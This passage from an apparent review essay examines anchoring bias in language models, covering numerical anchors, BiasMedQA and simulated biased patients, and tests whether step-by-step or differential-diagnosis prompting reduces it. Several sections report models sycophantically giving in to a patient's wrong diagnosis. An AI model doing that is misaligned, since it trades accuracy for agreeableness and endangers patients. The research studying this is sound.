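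The panel also complicates the case against prompts, because much of it amounts to an elaborate differential-diagnosis prompt, repeated each time new evidence arrives. One model reads the same case and plays every role. Ke's devil's advocate likewise sees the diagnosis it is supposed to question. If the problem is that the same model reads the same anchor, assigning that model another role doesn't help. A system can solve this problem only by keeping the anchor away from one of its parts, as Dual-Inf does when it works backwards from each disease, or as Zuo and colleagues tried to do by handing the final diagnosis to a second model.

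For the man with chest pain, the most useful feature of Microsoft's design may be its ability to order an ECG and wait for the result before committing to a diagnosis. It could also order too many tests. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a serious disease in a man who had only reflux.

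## Whether step-by-step prompting weakens a numerical anchor

Microsoft's study could not isolate the effect of reasoning on a first impression, but a numerical anchor allows a much simpler experiment. Researchers ask the same question with a high number and a low one, both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. If the instruction shrinks the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers, it has weakened the anchor's effect, even if the written steps never mention the anchor. Researchers don't have to judge whether the reasoning is sound or faithful.

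Researchers can also measure how far a numerical anchor shifts an answer, so they can detect a small improvement that would still leave a diagnosis wrong. They can choose a number unrelated to the question, whereas a patient's opinion about his own illness usually carries some information. But a model may ignore an irrelevant number and still follow a patient's opinion.

### Forecasts with an expert's hint

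Lou and Sun (preprint 2024, journal version 2026) asked language models 62 forecasting questions and ran each condition 30 times. Twelve of the questions used an expert's forecast as the anchor. On those, they tested four remedies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o: chain-of-thought prompting, asking the model to think about the principles behind the question, telling it to ignore that hint, and having it reflect on its answer.

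They concluded that none of the four was enough. In 24 comparisons (12 questions on each of two models), step-by-step prompting narrowed the gap between the high-hint and low-hint answers in 11 and widened it in 11. Variation between runs would produce a similar split even if the prompt had no effect on anchoring.

When asked for Sunday's temperature in Ottawa without a player's forecast, the model answered 68°F, which the prompt gave as the previous Sunday's temperature. With step-by-step prompting, its answers almost matched the player's forecast, at about 75.7 when the player expected 76 and 60.9 when the player expected 60. The anchor index is (75.7 − 60.9) ÷ (76 − 60), or about 0.93.

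Some of that movement may be reasonable, since a forecast is evidence. If last Sunday's temperature again misses by 7 degrees on average, a weight of 0.93 on the player's forecast is right only if players typically miss by about 2 degrees. Someone who had just checked a professional forecast might do that well, but a casual guesser would not. If the hints were good evidence, a remedy that made the model ignore them would make its estimates less accurate.

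Lou and Sun had more success when they showed the model both hints at once. Its answer for Ottawa was then 68.5, close to the original 68. They recommend collecting hints from several angles so that no single one dominates.

But 68 is also the midpoint between 60 and 76, so the model may have only averaged the two hints. The results on the other questions suggest that it did. Showing both hints worked when the model's original answer lay between them. It failed on four questions where the original answer lay outside them, and there the model's new answers were close to the midpoint of the hints. If the model's own estimate for Ottawa had been 50, and that estimate and the two players' hints were equally reliable, the best answer would be the average of all three, which is 62. A model that averages only the hints would answer 68, giving its own estimate no weight.

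Balancing one anchor with another therefore requires knowing roughly where the answer lies. This method also has no clear equivalent in diagnosis. If the man with chest pain blames reflux and his wife fears a heart attack, the two explanations have no midpoint, although her remark might keep both possibilities open.

*Human bias in AI models?* (Nguyen, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for anchoring in financial forecasts. All four anchored on high or low values mentioned earlier in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting and an instruction to ignore the earlier text had limited and inconsistent benefits.

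### Two kinds of anchoring question

Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. Sixty of them follow the procedure of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The model first answers whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates it. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question. For example, the model is given a sentence about 514 phone notifications and then has to estimate how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (the answer is 15).

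The researchers put each question to most models 100 times per condition and discarded the highest and lowest 15% of the answers. With their thresholds of 0.4 for the anchor index on two-step questions and 0.2 for the relative error on the others, some of the results were:

| Model | Average anchor index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
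|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, anchored least, but R1's lead over GPT-4o was about two questions in a hundred, and it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on irrelevant numbers. Larger models also tended to anchor less, whether or not they were reasoning models. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3 only in its thinking mode, so we can't tell from their results how much of its advantage comes from thinking.

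In the two-step questions, moving towards the anchor can also improve a model's answer. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know and set the anchors between half and twice the true value. For annual water use by the world's avocado growers, the true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A model whose own guess was 50 billion would get closer to the true figure by moving towards either anchor. The model has no way to know that the anchors are near the true value, but people who ask "higher or lower than 2,500?" usually choose a number in the right region. The irrelevant numbers are therefore a purer test of anchoring.

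### Careful thinking and independent criteria

Huang and colleagues also tried remedies on two smaller models. The first told the model to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously. The second gave the model another turn to rethink its answer. The third, which they call Anti-DP, has two phases. Before it accepts any reference value, the model has to identify its own criteria for the answer and consider how it would judge the question if nobody had supplied a number. It has up to 128 tokens for this, and then gives a final answer. The shares of questions anchored were:

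| Prompt | Llama, two-step | Llama, irrelevant number | Llama, all | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, irrelevant number | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| Two phases | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

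The instruction to think carefully did not reduce the total for either model. But this is weak evidence against chain-of-thought prompting, because the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question, told the models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left them little opportunity to write any steps. The result is closer to the finding that general warnings don't work on people.

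The two-phase prompt made the models write something first, and it halved Llama's anchoring on two-step questions. An extra turn alone doesn't explain the gain, since rethinking the answer barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse. But the prompt combines written reasoning with a warning about reference values, so either might be responsible. A useful control would have the model write 128 tokens of ordinary step-by-step reasoning with no mention of a reference value.

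The two-phase prompt made both models' estimates worse when the number was irrelevant, and for Qwen this cancelled the prompt's entire benefit. One possible reason is that the prompt draws attention to a number the model would otherwise have ignored. Another is that writing out criteria may lead the model to use different estimation methods from run to run, which would raise the relative error even without any pull towards the anchor.

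Supplying a relevant fact did no better overall. When Huang and colleagues asked how many pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away, they told the model that the UK has about 27.8 million households. Facts like this raised the share of questions anchored from 34.7% to 50.5% in Llama and left it at 40.0% in Qwen. Helpful facts often contain numbers, which may act as additional anchors.

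### The pull before any reasoning

A model can show anchoring without writing out any reasoning. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured anchoring in six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, without having them write anything. He adapted the wheel-of-fortune question to other groups of countries, such as the Asian or French-speaking members of the United Nations. For each prompt, he computed the probability the model assigned to each of 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, and used these to calculate an expected answer.

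This method can detect a shift that a median would miss. Suppose a model answers "20%" with probability 0.6 and "60%" with probability 0.4. The expected answer is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected answer rises to 38%, but the median of many sampled answers would probably still be 20%.

High anchors usually raised the models' expected answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Dividing by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people, although the human figure comes from a single question. Valencia-Clavijo used old, small models and didn't test step-by-step prompting or reasoning models. But the anchors affected the answers before any reasoning could begin, so rationalisation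 can't be the only cause.

He also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities by deleting parts of the prompt in every combination. These results were less consistent. In GPT-Neo, a high anchor usually raised the expected answer but often contributed less to the probabilities than a low one did. This may be because he averaged the contribution over all 101 answers, so it reflects whether the anchor made percentages in general more likely, rather than whether it favoured high ones.

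### Tracing an anchor through the layers

Huang and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to find where an anchor has its effect. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. The method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the important words, including the anchor, so that its prediction changes.
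3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations for one word at one layer, and measure how far the prediction returns to the original.

If P is the model's original set of probabilities for the next token, the score for that word and layer is

importance = D(P, noisy prediction) − D(P, restored prediction)

where D is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the noise moves the prediction a distance of 2.0 and restoring the word "higher" at layer 5 reduces this to 0.5, "higher" has an importance of 1.5 at that layer.

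On the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers but hardly at all after the middle ones. Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow and suggest that reasoning can dilute it by adding other information to the context. They support this with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, where the anchor came up less often on questions where the model resisted it. But a model that can work out an answer has little need to discuss the anchor, so its resistance could explain why the anchor came up less often.

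The tracing covered only one model and ten questions, all ones on which the model had anchored. The word "shallow" may also be misleading, because a model copies information from earlier words to later ones as it processes text. Once it has copied the anchor's value forward, restoring the anchor's own activations would change little, even if the value still determined the answer. The model may read the anchor in its early layers while the anchor's influence continues elsewhere.

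In a larger study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found a different pattern in a different family of models. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. Before each question they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained the anchor number, and in a control version they replaced the number with Xs. They then ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each raised the model's preference for the anchor's option relative to the correct one.

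The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of two Llama models, but mostly in the middle and later layers of two Qwen models. Within each model, about two-thirds of the top connections were the same for high and low anchors, which suggests that a repair for one might also work for the other. Because the test was multiple-choice, it is unclear whether the same connections matter when a model writes its own estimate. Still, the result makes it risky to explain the benefits of reasoning by saying that anchors act in early layers, since that may be specific to Llama.

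### Haggling with a reasoning model

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in conversation. One model tried to sell another an item from a set of 161 online listings. In the anchoring condition, the researchers instructed the seller to open above its target price. In a third condition, the buyer also knew that the seller was using this tactic. They ran each condition 322 times.

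They measured the outcome by the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price, 0 if it pays the most it should accept, and negative if it pays more:

utility = (maximum acceptable price − price paid) ÷ (maximum acceptable price − target price)

In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. The researchers' formula puts the buyer's maximum at $2,244, a figure neither model saw. Without the tactic, GPT-4o as the buyer agreed to $2,150, a utility of 94 ÷ 714, or 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, the buyer agreed to $2,450, a utility of −0.29. The anchor therefore cost it 0.42. The average losses were:

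| Buyer | Loss when the seller opened high | Loss when the buyer knew the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring and that long reasoning reduces it. The table supports this for QwQ, a model built from Qwen2.5, but for o1 only when the buyer knew about the tactic. When the buyer didn't know, o1 got better prices than GPT-4o overall, but a high opening offer worsened its results just as much as GPT-4o's.

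The comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5 is better because the models share a base, but QwQ's extra training may have changed how well it bargains as well as how long it reasons. The result for o1 suggests that reasoning may help most when the prompt identifies the anchor and explains why the seller chose it. That would fit the two-phase prompt's success on two-step questions, but not its failure on irrelevant numbers.

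A higher price also doesn't prove that the buyer came to think the item was worth more. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a correlation of 0.716 between the opening offer and the final price when GPT-4 bargained with itself, and both sides tended to split the difference. If the apartment's buyer opened at $1,530 and the two sides met halfway, raising the seller's opening offer from $2,550 to $2,750 would raise the price by $100, whatever the buyer believed. A reasoning model could resist the anchor just by bargaining harder. When the apartment's seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer knew the tactic, GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing towards its own target and settled at $1,950.

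### Turning reasoning on and off

Unlike these studies, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions with each model's reasoning turned on and off. Kraishan used 30 management scenarios covering six biases, with five scenarios about anchoring, and sampled every condition ten times. He also compared DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model, whose reasoning he could not turn off, with their non-reasoning counterparts.

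The models answered on a numbered scale, and an anchoring score of 1 would mean that the anchor moved the answer from one end to the other. The average score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Every model's answers moved towards the anchor, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20. More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, which was as strong at the highest amount of reasoning as with none. Across all six biases, the reasoning versions scored slightly worse than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

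With only five anchoring scenarios, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Kraishan also allowed up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but Claude used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how several thousand tokens of reasoning would affect those two models. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600, and its bias scores did not reliably fall when it used more.

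Kraishan also tried a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the reduction is real, it is surprising given that R1 mentioned the anchor more often when its answer followed the anchor. Perhaps restating every number gives the anchor no more prominence than the others, whereas a model that mentions the anchor unprompted is already using it.

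Confidence, rather than reasoning, might explain why reasoning models do better in some comparisons. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models resist irrelevant numbers when they strongly favour one answer, whether or not that answer is right. Post-training changed the strength of this relationship. A reasoning model could therefore have a low anchor index because its training made it more confident, rather than because it weighs the anchor better. This kind of resistance would not help the man with chest pain if the model were already confident that he had reflux.

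Asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to work in steps increased anchoring as often as it reduced it, while models trained to reason often anchor less than ordinary ones. But the models compared also differ in many other ways, and the advantage did not appear when Kraishan turned reasoning on and off in the same model. The most promising prompt so far is the two-phase one, which had Llama set its own criteria before accepting an outside number, but it worked only when the number was part of the question.

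## Whether asking for a differential resists a suggested diagnosis

When the anchor is a suggested diagnosis, researchers measure its effect by the loss in accuracy rather than by a shift in an estimate. If differential-diagnosis prompting reduces anchoring, it should shrink that loss and help more on questions with a wrong suggestion than on questions without one.

### One misleading sentence

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of this kind built from 1,273 MedQA questions. The test adds one sentence favouring a wrong option to each question, in seven versions that imitate biases found in physicians. In the version closest to the man with chest pain, the patient is convinced that medical sources support the wrong option. In others, most of the model's colleagues believe that option is correct,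 doctors most often make that diagnosis, or the model recently made it in a similar patient. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first.

All six models lost accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 72.7% to an average of 67.3% across the seven versions, and GPT-3.5 fell from 49.7% to 31.1%. The patient's conviction lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 2.9 points but lowered GPT-3.5's by 20.9.

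Schmidgall and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a short warning about the bias in question, such as a reminder that patients' internet research can be misleading. The second was a worked example in which the answer followed the misleading sentence, with a label calling it a mistake. The third added another example that resisted the sentence and gave the right answer. For the three strongest models, the average losses in percentage points were:

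| Model | No remedy | Warning | Wrong example | Wrong and right examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The warning helped all three models. Warnings usually help people less. The examples helped GPT-4 most but made Mixtral more likely to follow the suggestion, perhaps because it copied the pattern of choosing whatever the added sentence favoured.

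These losses compare accuracy on questions with and without the misleading sentence, which separates better resistance from a general improvement. The wrong example raised GPT-4's accuracy on misleading questions by 5.7 points, enough to make up its loss, but only 2.1 points of that came from better resistance, because a worked example also raised its accuracy on unaltered questions by 3.6 points. The same check isn't available for the warning. The reported accuracy on unaltered questions is identical with and without the warning for all six models, which suggests that nobody ran it on those questions.

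None of the remedies asked for a differential. The closest was the warning about common diagnoses, which told the model to consider all possibilities and rely on the evidence in the case. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on those questions from 62.7% to 72.0%. GPT-4 could not write the possibilities down, so any benefit came from the instruction alone.

Newer models do better on the same questions. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran BiasMedQA on eight models as part of a wider study of bias. The results for the five largest include:

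| Model | Accuracy without a suggestion | Average loss | Loss from the patient's conviction | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 92.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0% | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 6.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | 14.4 | 12.0 | 25.1 |

DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when the question included a statement that a wrong diagnosis was the one doctors make most often. GPT-4.1 lost more on average than the smaller version of the model, so more capable models were not always more resistant.

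Mekky and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning made o4-mini less sensitive to the framing. But o4-mini was the only reasoning model in the study and also had the most medical knowledge, so confidence in the right answer could explain its resistance instead. Comparing DeepSeek V3 with R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, would have better isolated the effect of reasoning. The study did not test any remedies.

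### A patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues replaced the added sentence with a conversation and compared a step-by-step prompt with one meant to broaden the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in the same 1,273 MedQA cases. The unbiased patient gave a full and accurate account of the case. The biased patient adopted the most misleading wrong option as his own diagnosis and held to it throughout. He stressed the findings that fitted it and played down the rest, but left nothing out, so a model that weighed all the findings could still reach the right answer.

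The model playing the doctor never saw the original question text and had to get its information from three rounds of dialogue. It then received the whole record and had to choose one of four options, giving only the letter and no explanation. Zuo and colleagues ran every condition three times. The accuracies were:

| Model | Unbiased patient | Biased patient | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
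| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |

Accuracy with the unbiased patient was within six points of accuracy on the plain written questions, so the conversation itself was not the problem. GPT-3.5 scored 25%, the same as random guessing would, but it was not guessing, because 81% of its errors matched the patient's diagnosis. It therefore agreed with him in about 61% of all cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.7% of errors matched the patient's diagnosis, or about 16% of all cases.

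This patient is more persuasive than most real ones. He often used the exact medical wording of the wrong option, such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", so his opinion clearly identified one of the four answer choices. Zuo and colleagues describe the design as a stress test that may overestimate the harm in routine consultations. MedQA also includes questions about treatment and professional ethics, where a list of possible diagnoses is less useful.

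### What the prompts changed

Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts on the biased patient. Two were the "all-inclusive" prompt, which they describe as emphasising a comprehensive differential diagnosis, and the "step-by-step" prompt, which asks the model to separate objective from subjective content. The third, a "bias-aware" prompt, tells it to look for bias in the patient's statements by distinguishing his assertions from clinical facts. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

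| Model | All-inclusive | Step-by-step | Bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3.7 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | +4.8 | −2.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +5.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.5 | −7.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +4.3 | −2.5 | +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.6 | −5.9 | +7.8 |

Only the all-inclusive prompt helped every model. With GPT-4o, the biased patient lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 73.8%, a loss of about 108 cases out of 1,273. The prompt raised it to 78.6%, recovering 4.8 of the 8.5 points lost, or about 61 cases. Repeated runs of the same condition differed by less than about a point, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain.

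The step-by-step prompt made four of the six models worse, but this is weak evidence against chain-of-thought prompting. The models could write out steps during the three rounds of dialogue, but had to give only a letter when choosing an answer. The prompt also prescribed one particular step that may do harm. Physicians use "subjective" for everything a patient reports, including real symptoms. Everything known about the man with chest pain comes from his message, and there will be no objective data until someone does an ECG. A model that discounts the subjective part of his case would disregard the burning pain and the smoking along with his opinion about reflux.

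The step-by-step and bias-aware prompts both tell the model to separate the patient's claims from the facts, yet GPT-3.5 lost 5.9 points with one and gained 7.8 with the other. A gap of nearly 14 points between such similar instructions suggests that details of wording can matter more than the kind of prompt. The result for the all-inclusive prompt may also depend on its wording, since Zuo and colleagues tested only one version. That version does not require the model to name alternatives, so the experiment did not test the comparison of evidence that advocates consider most useful.

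### Better resistance or better diagnosis

The all-inclusive prompt might have helped GPT-4o resist the patient, or it might simply have made it a better diagnostician. To tell these apart, researchers need to run the prompt on unbiased patients as well and calculate

reduction in anchoring = gain with biased patients − gain with unbiased patients

Zuo and colleagues report the prompts' results only for biased patients. If the prompt left GPT-4o's accuracy with unbiased patients at 82.3%, the patient's bias would lower accuracy by 82.3 − 78.6 = 3.7 points, less than half the original loss. If the prompt also raised accuracy with unbiased patients by 4.8 points, to 87.1%, the bias would still lower accuracy by 8.5 points, and the prompt would not have reduced anchoring.

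The results across models suggest that asking for a differential helps generally, rather than specifically countering the patient's suggestion. If the prompt removed a fixed share of the anchor's effect, it would help most where that effect was largest. But GPT-3.5 lost 39.0 points when the patient suggested a diagnosis and regained 4.6 with the prompt, while GPT-4o lost 8.5 and regained 4.8. Across the six models, the size of the gain was almost unrelated to the size of the loss. Weaker models may be worse at following the instruction, though, which would hide such a relation.

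Savage and colleagues, however, found that their differential prompt hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA when nobody suggested a diagnosis. If Zuo and colleagues' all-inclusive prompt also has little effect without a suggestion, most of GPT-4o's 4.8-point gain would have to come from better resistance to the suggested diagnosis. But both of the prompts Savage and colleagues compared asked for written reasoning, while Zuo and colleagues' baseline didn't, so comparing the two studies can't settle where the gain came from.

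*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) studied a different problem but included the missing condition. It retold 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinician's, a patient's with many worries about money and work, and a patient's framed by family, tradition and metaphor. Another model checked that each version kept all the original facts. The 11 open models in the main comparison averaged 64.5% on the clinician's version and 54.7% on the patients' versions.

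In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version reads "no hallucinations". Eight of the 11 models diagnosed the clinical version correctly. With the patient's version, eight of the 11 chose a different dementia whose hallmark is visual hallucinations, as if he had reported having them.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the patients' versions and by 3.1 points on the clinician's version. The gap between them did not narrow significantly in any of the 11 models, so the gain on the patients' versions does little to show better resistance to the way patients talk. An instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the gap by 14%, mostly by making the models worse on the clinician's version.

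Zuo and colleagues' gains are about the same size, so most of them could be general too. But the two experiments differ in important ways, since the patients in Singh and colleagues' study did not propose a diagnosis, their accounts were more than twice as long as the clinician's, and no prompt asked for a differential. The models in that study were also small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

Singh and colleagues had more success when they had each model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary, without emotion, metaphor or any suggested diagnosis, and then answer from the summary alone. This cut the accuracy gap between the clinician's version and the patients' versions from 9.8 to 4.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the patients' versions but fell by 1.2 points on the clinician's version, and the models sometimes invented plausible details in their summaries.

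For the man with chest pain, the summary might read, "58-year-old smoker, burning central chest pain since lunch, history of reflux." This keeps the history and drops the opinion. It also drops the word "again", which is evidence if it means the pain feels like his earlier attacks. No one has tested whether rewriting helps when a patient insists on a specific wrong diagnosis.

### Making the model less random

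Zuo and colleagues also tried changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most probable token even more likely to be chosen, and at a temperature of 0 the software always picks it.

Suppose the patient's opinion leads a model to assign a 60% probability to the wrong letter and 40% to the right one. At a temperature of 1, it answers correctly 40% of the time. At 0.3, it does so about 21% of the time, and at 0 it never does. If the right letter had been more probable, lowering the temperature would have increased accuracy.

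The results broadly fit this account. Lower temperatures raised accuracy with unbiased patients by up to 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With biased patients, they did not consistently help the stronger models and lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by as much as 13.3 points. Because a simple change of settings can improve GPT-4o's general accuracy by three points, a general gain of similar size from a prompt is easier to believe.

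### Handing the diagnosis to a second model

Zuo and colleagues got much larger gains by having one model talk to the patient and another, o1-mini, read the record and choose the diagnosis. With the biased patient, accuracy rose by 38.7 points when GPT-3.5 conducted the consultation and by 30.3 points when Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did. When GPT-4o conducted it, accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.8%.

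They summarise the benefit as the share of the lost accuracy that the second model recovered, which was 138.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A recovery of more than 100% is a sign that the figure includes something besides resistance. In this part of the study, they did test unbiased patients, so the loss can be calculated properly:

| Model that talked to the patient | o1-mini's accuracy, unbiased patient | o1-mini's accuracy, biased patient | Loss with o1-mini diagnosing | Loss with one model doing both |
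|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.0% | 75.5% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 72.8% | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.5% | 67.3% | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.8% | 67.2% | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 78.3% | 65.8% | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 63.7% | 14.8 | 39.0 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 2.1 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the second model raised accuracy by 9.7 points with the biased patient and 8.2 with the unbiased one, so only 1.5 points came from better resistance to the bias. For the four weaker models, the accuracy lost to the patient's bias fell by roughly 40 to 60%. For GPT-4o, the bias lowered accuracy more with o1-mini diagnosing than without it.

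When o1-mini conducted the consultation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% with unbiased patients to 85.1% with biased ones. When it instead read GPT-4o's consultations with biased patients, it scored 72.8% (last row), more than 12 points lower. Poor history-taking by GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the difference, because reading its consultations with unbiased patients lowered o1-mini's accuracy by only 2 points.

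A likelier reason, which Zuo and colleagues also suggest, is that the first model's replies reinforce the patient's story. If GPT-4o tells the man that his symptoms sound like reflux, the record contains a doctor's agreement as well as the patient's opinion. Consistency training similarly helped little when the model's side of the chat already contained a wrong answer. The arrangement might work better if the first model passed on a summary of the findings without anyone's opinion, as in Singh and colleagues' rewriting. Giving the first model the all-inclusive prompt might also help, though Zuo and colleagues proposed this without trying it.

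The small loss for o1-mini does not by itself show that its reasoning protected it, because the model was also more accurate than the others to begin with, as o4-mini was on BiasMedQA.

### Newer models and patients who push back

All the models in Zuo and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of it on current models. Two studies from autumn 2026 come close, because their models either list several diagnoses or are told to look for more than one.

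In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases from MedQA and a harder collection of case reports. Each model saw the full case at the start and ranked its top five diagnoses. A simulated patient then pushed a wrong diagnosis for three turns, and the model gave a new ranked list after each turn. The patient added no clinical information, so any movement towards the patient's belief was a response to pressure.

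When the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong but close to the right one, the nine models moved that suggestion to the top of the list in 32.1% of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that power the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants. Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma 3 27B put the invented disease first in 50.0% of conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 5.

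Writing out a differential is not enough to stop a model from giving in to a patient's suggested diagnosis, even when the model writes one before hearing the patient's opinion and again after every turn. It may still help, but every model wrote a list in every conversation, so the results do not show how often the same models would have given in without one. The lists also contained only ranked diagnoses and confidence scores, and the models did not have to compare the evidence for each diagnosis.

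Many of the changes in leading diagnosis were to something other than what the patient suggested. When the patient suggested a close but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's in only 15.7%. A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for one. Anchoring on a suggestion can't explain that, and Manoranjan and colleagues attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to be too agreeable towards their users. Asking for a differential may even make it easier for a model to give way, because it can replace the first diagnosis with the next one on the list.

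This pressure may also explain a contrast with Linzmayer and Elhadad, who found that a single sentence from a patient moved GPT-5.4 by only 4 points. When the sentence pointed to the right option, every model chose that option more than 88% of the time, including R1-14B, which had been right only 47% of the time without help. Like consistency training, a prompt that made models disregard suggestions would lose this benefit.

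*CLIMB* (2026) tests language models in consultations with patients who have two conditions. The models were instructed not to stop at one diagnosis, but they still tended to miss the second. When both conditions were equally severe, GPT-5.6 found the one whose symptoms opened the consultation about twice as often as the other. Nobody had suggested a diagnosis, so the anchor was what the patient mentioned first. The instruction did not remove the anchor's effect, and there was no comparison without the instruction to show whether it reduced the effect.

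The diagnosis a patient suggests can also move to the top of the list without removing the others. If the man with chest pain insists three times that he has reflux, a model might move reflux from second place to first and still keep a heart attack on the list. His safety then depends on whether the model recommends an ECG.

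## Whether models keep a diagnosis open until the evidence is in

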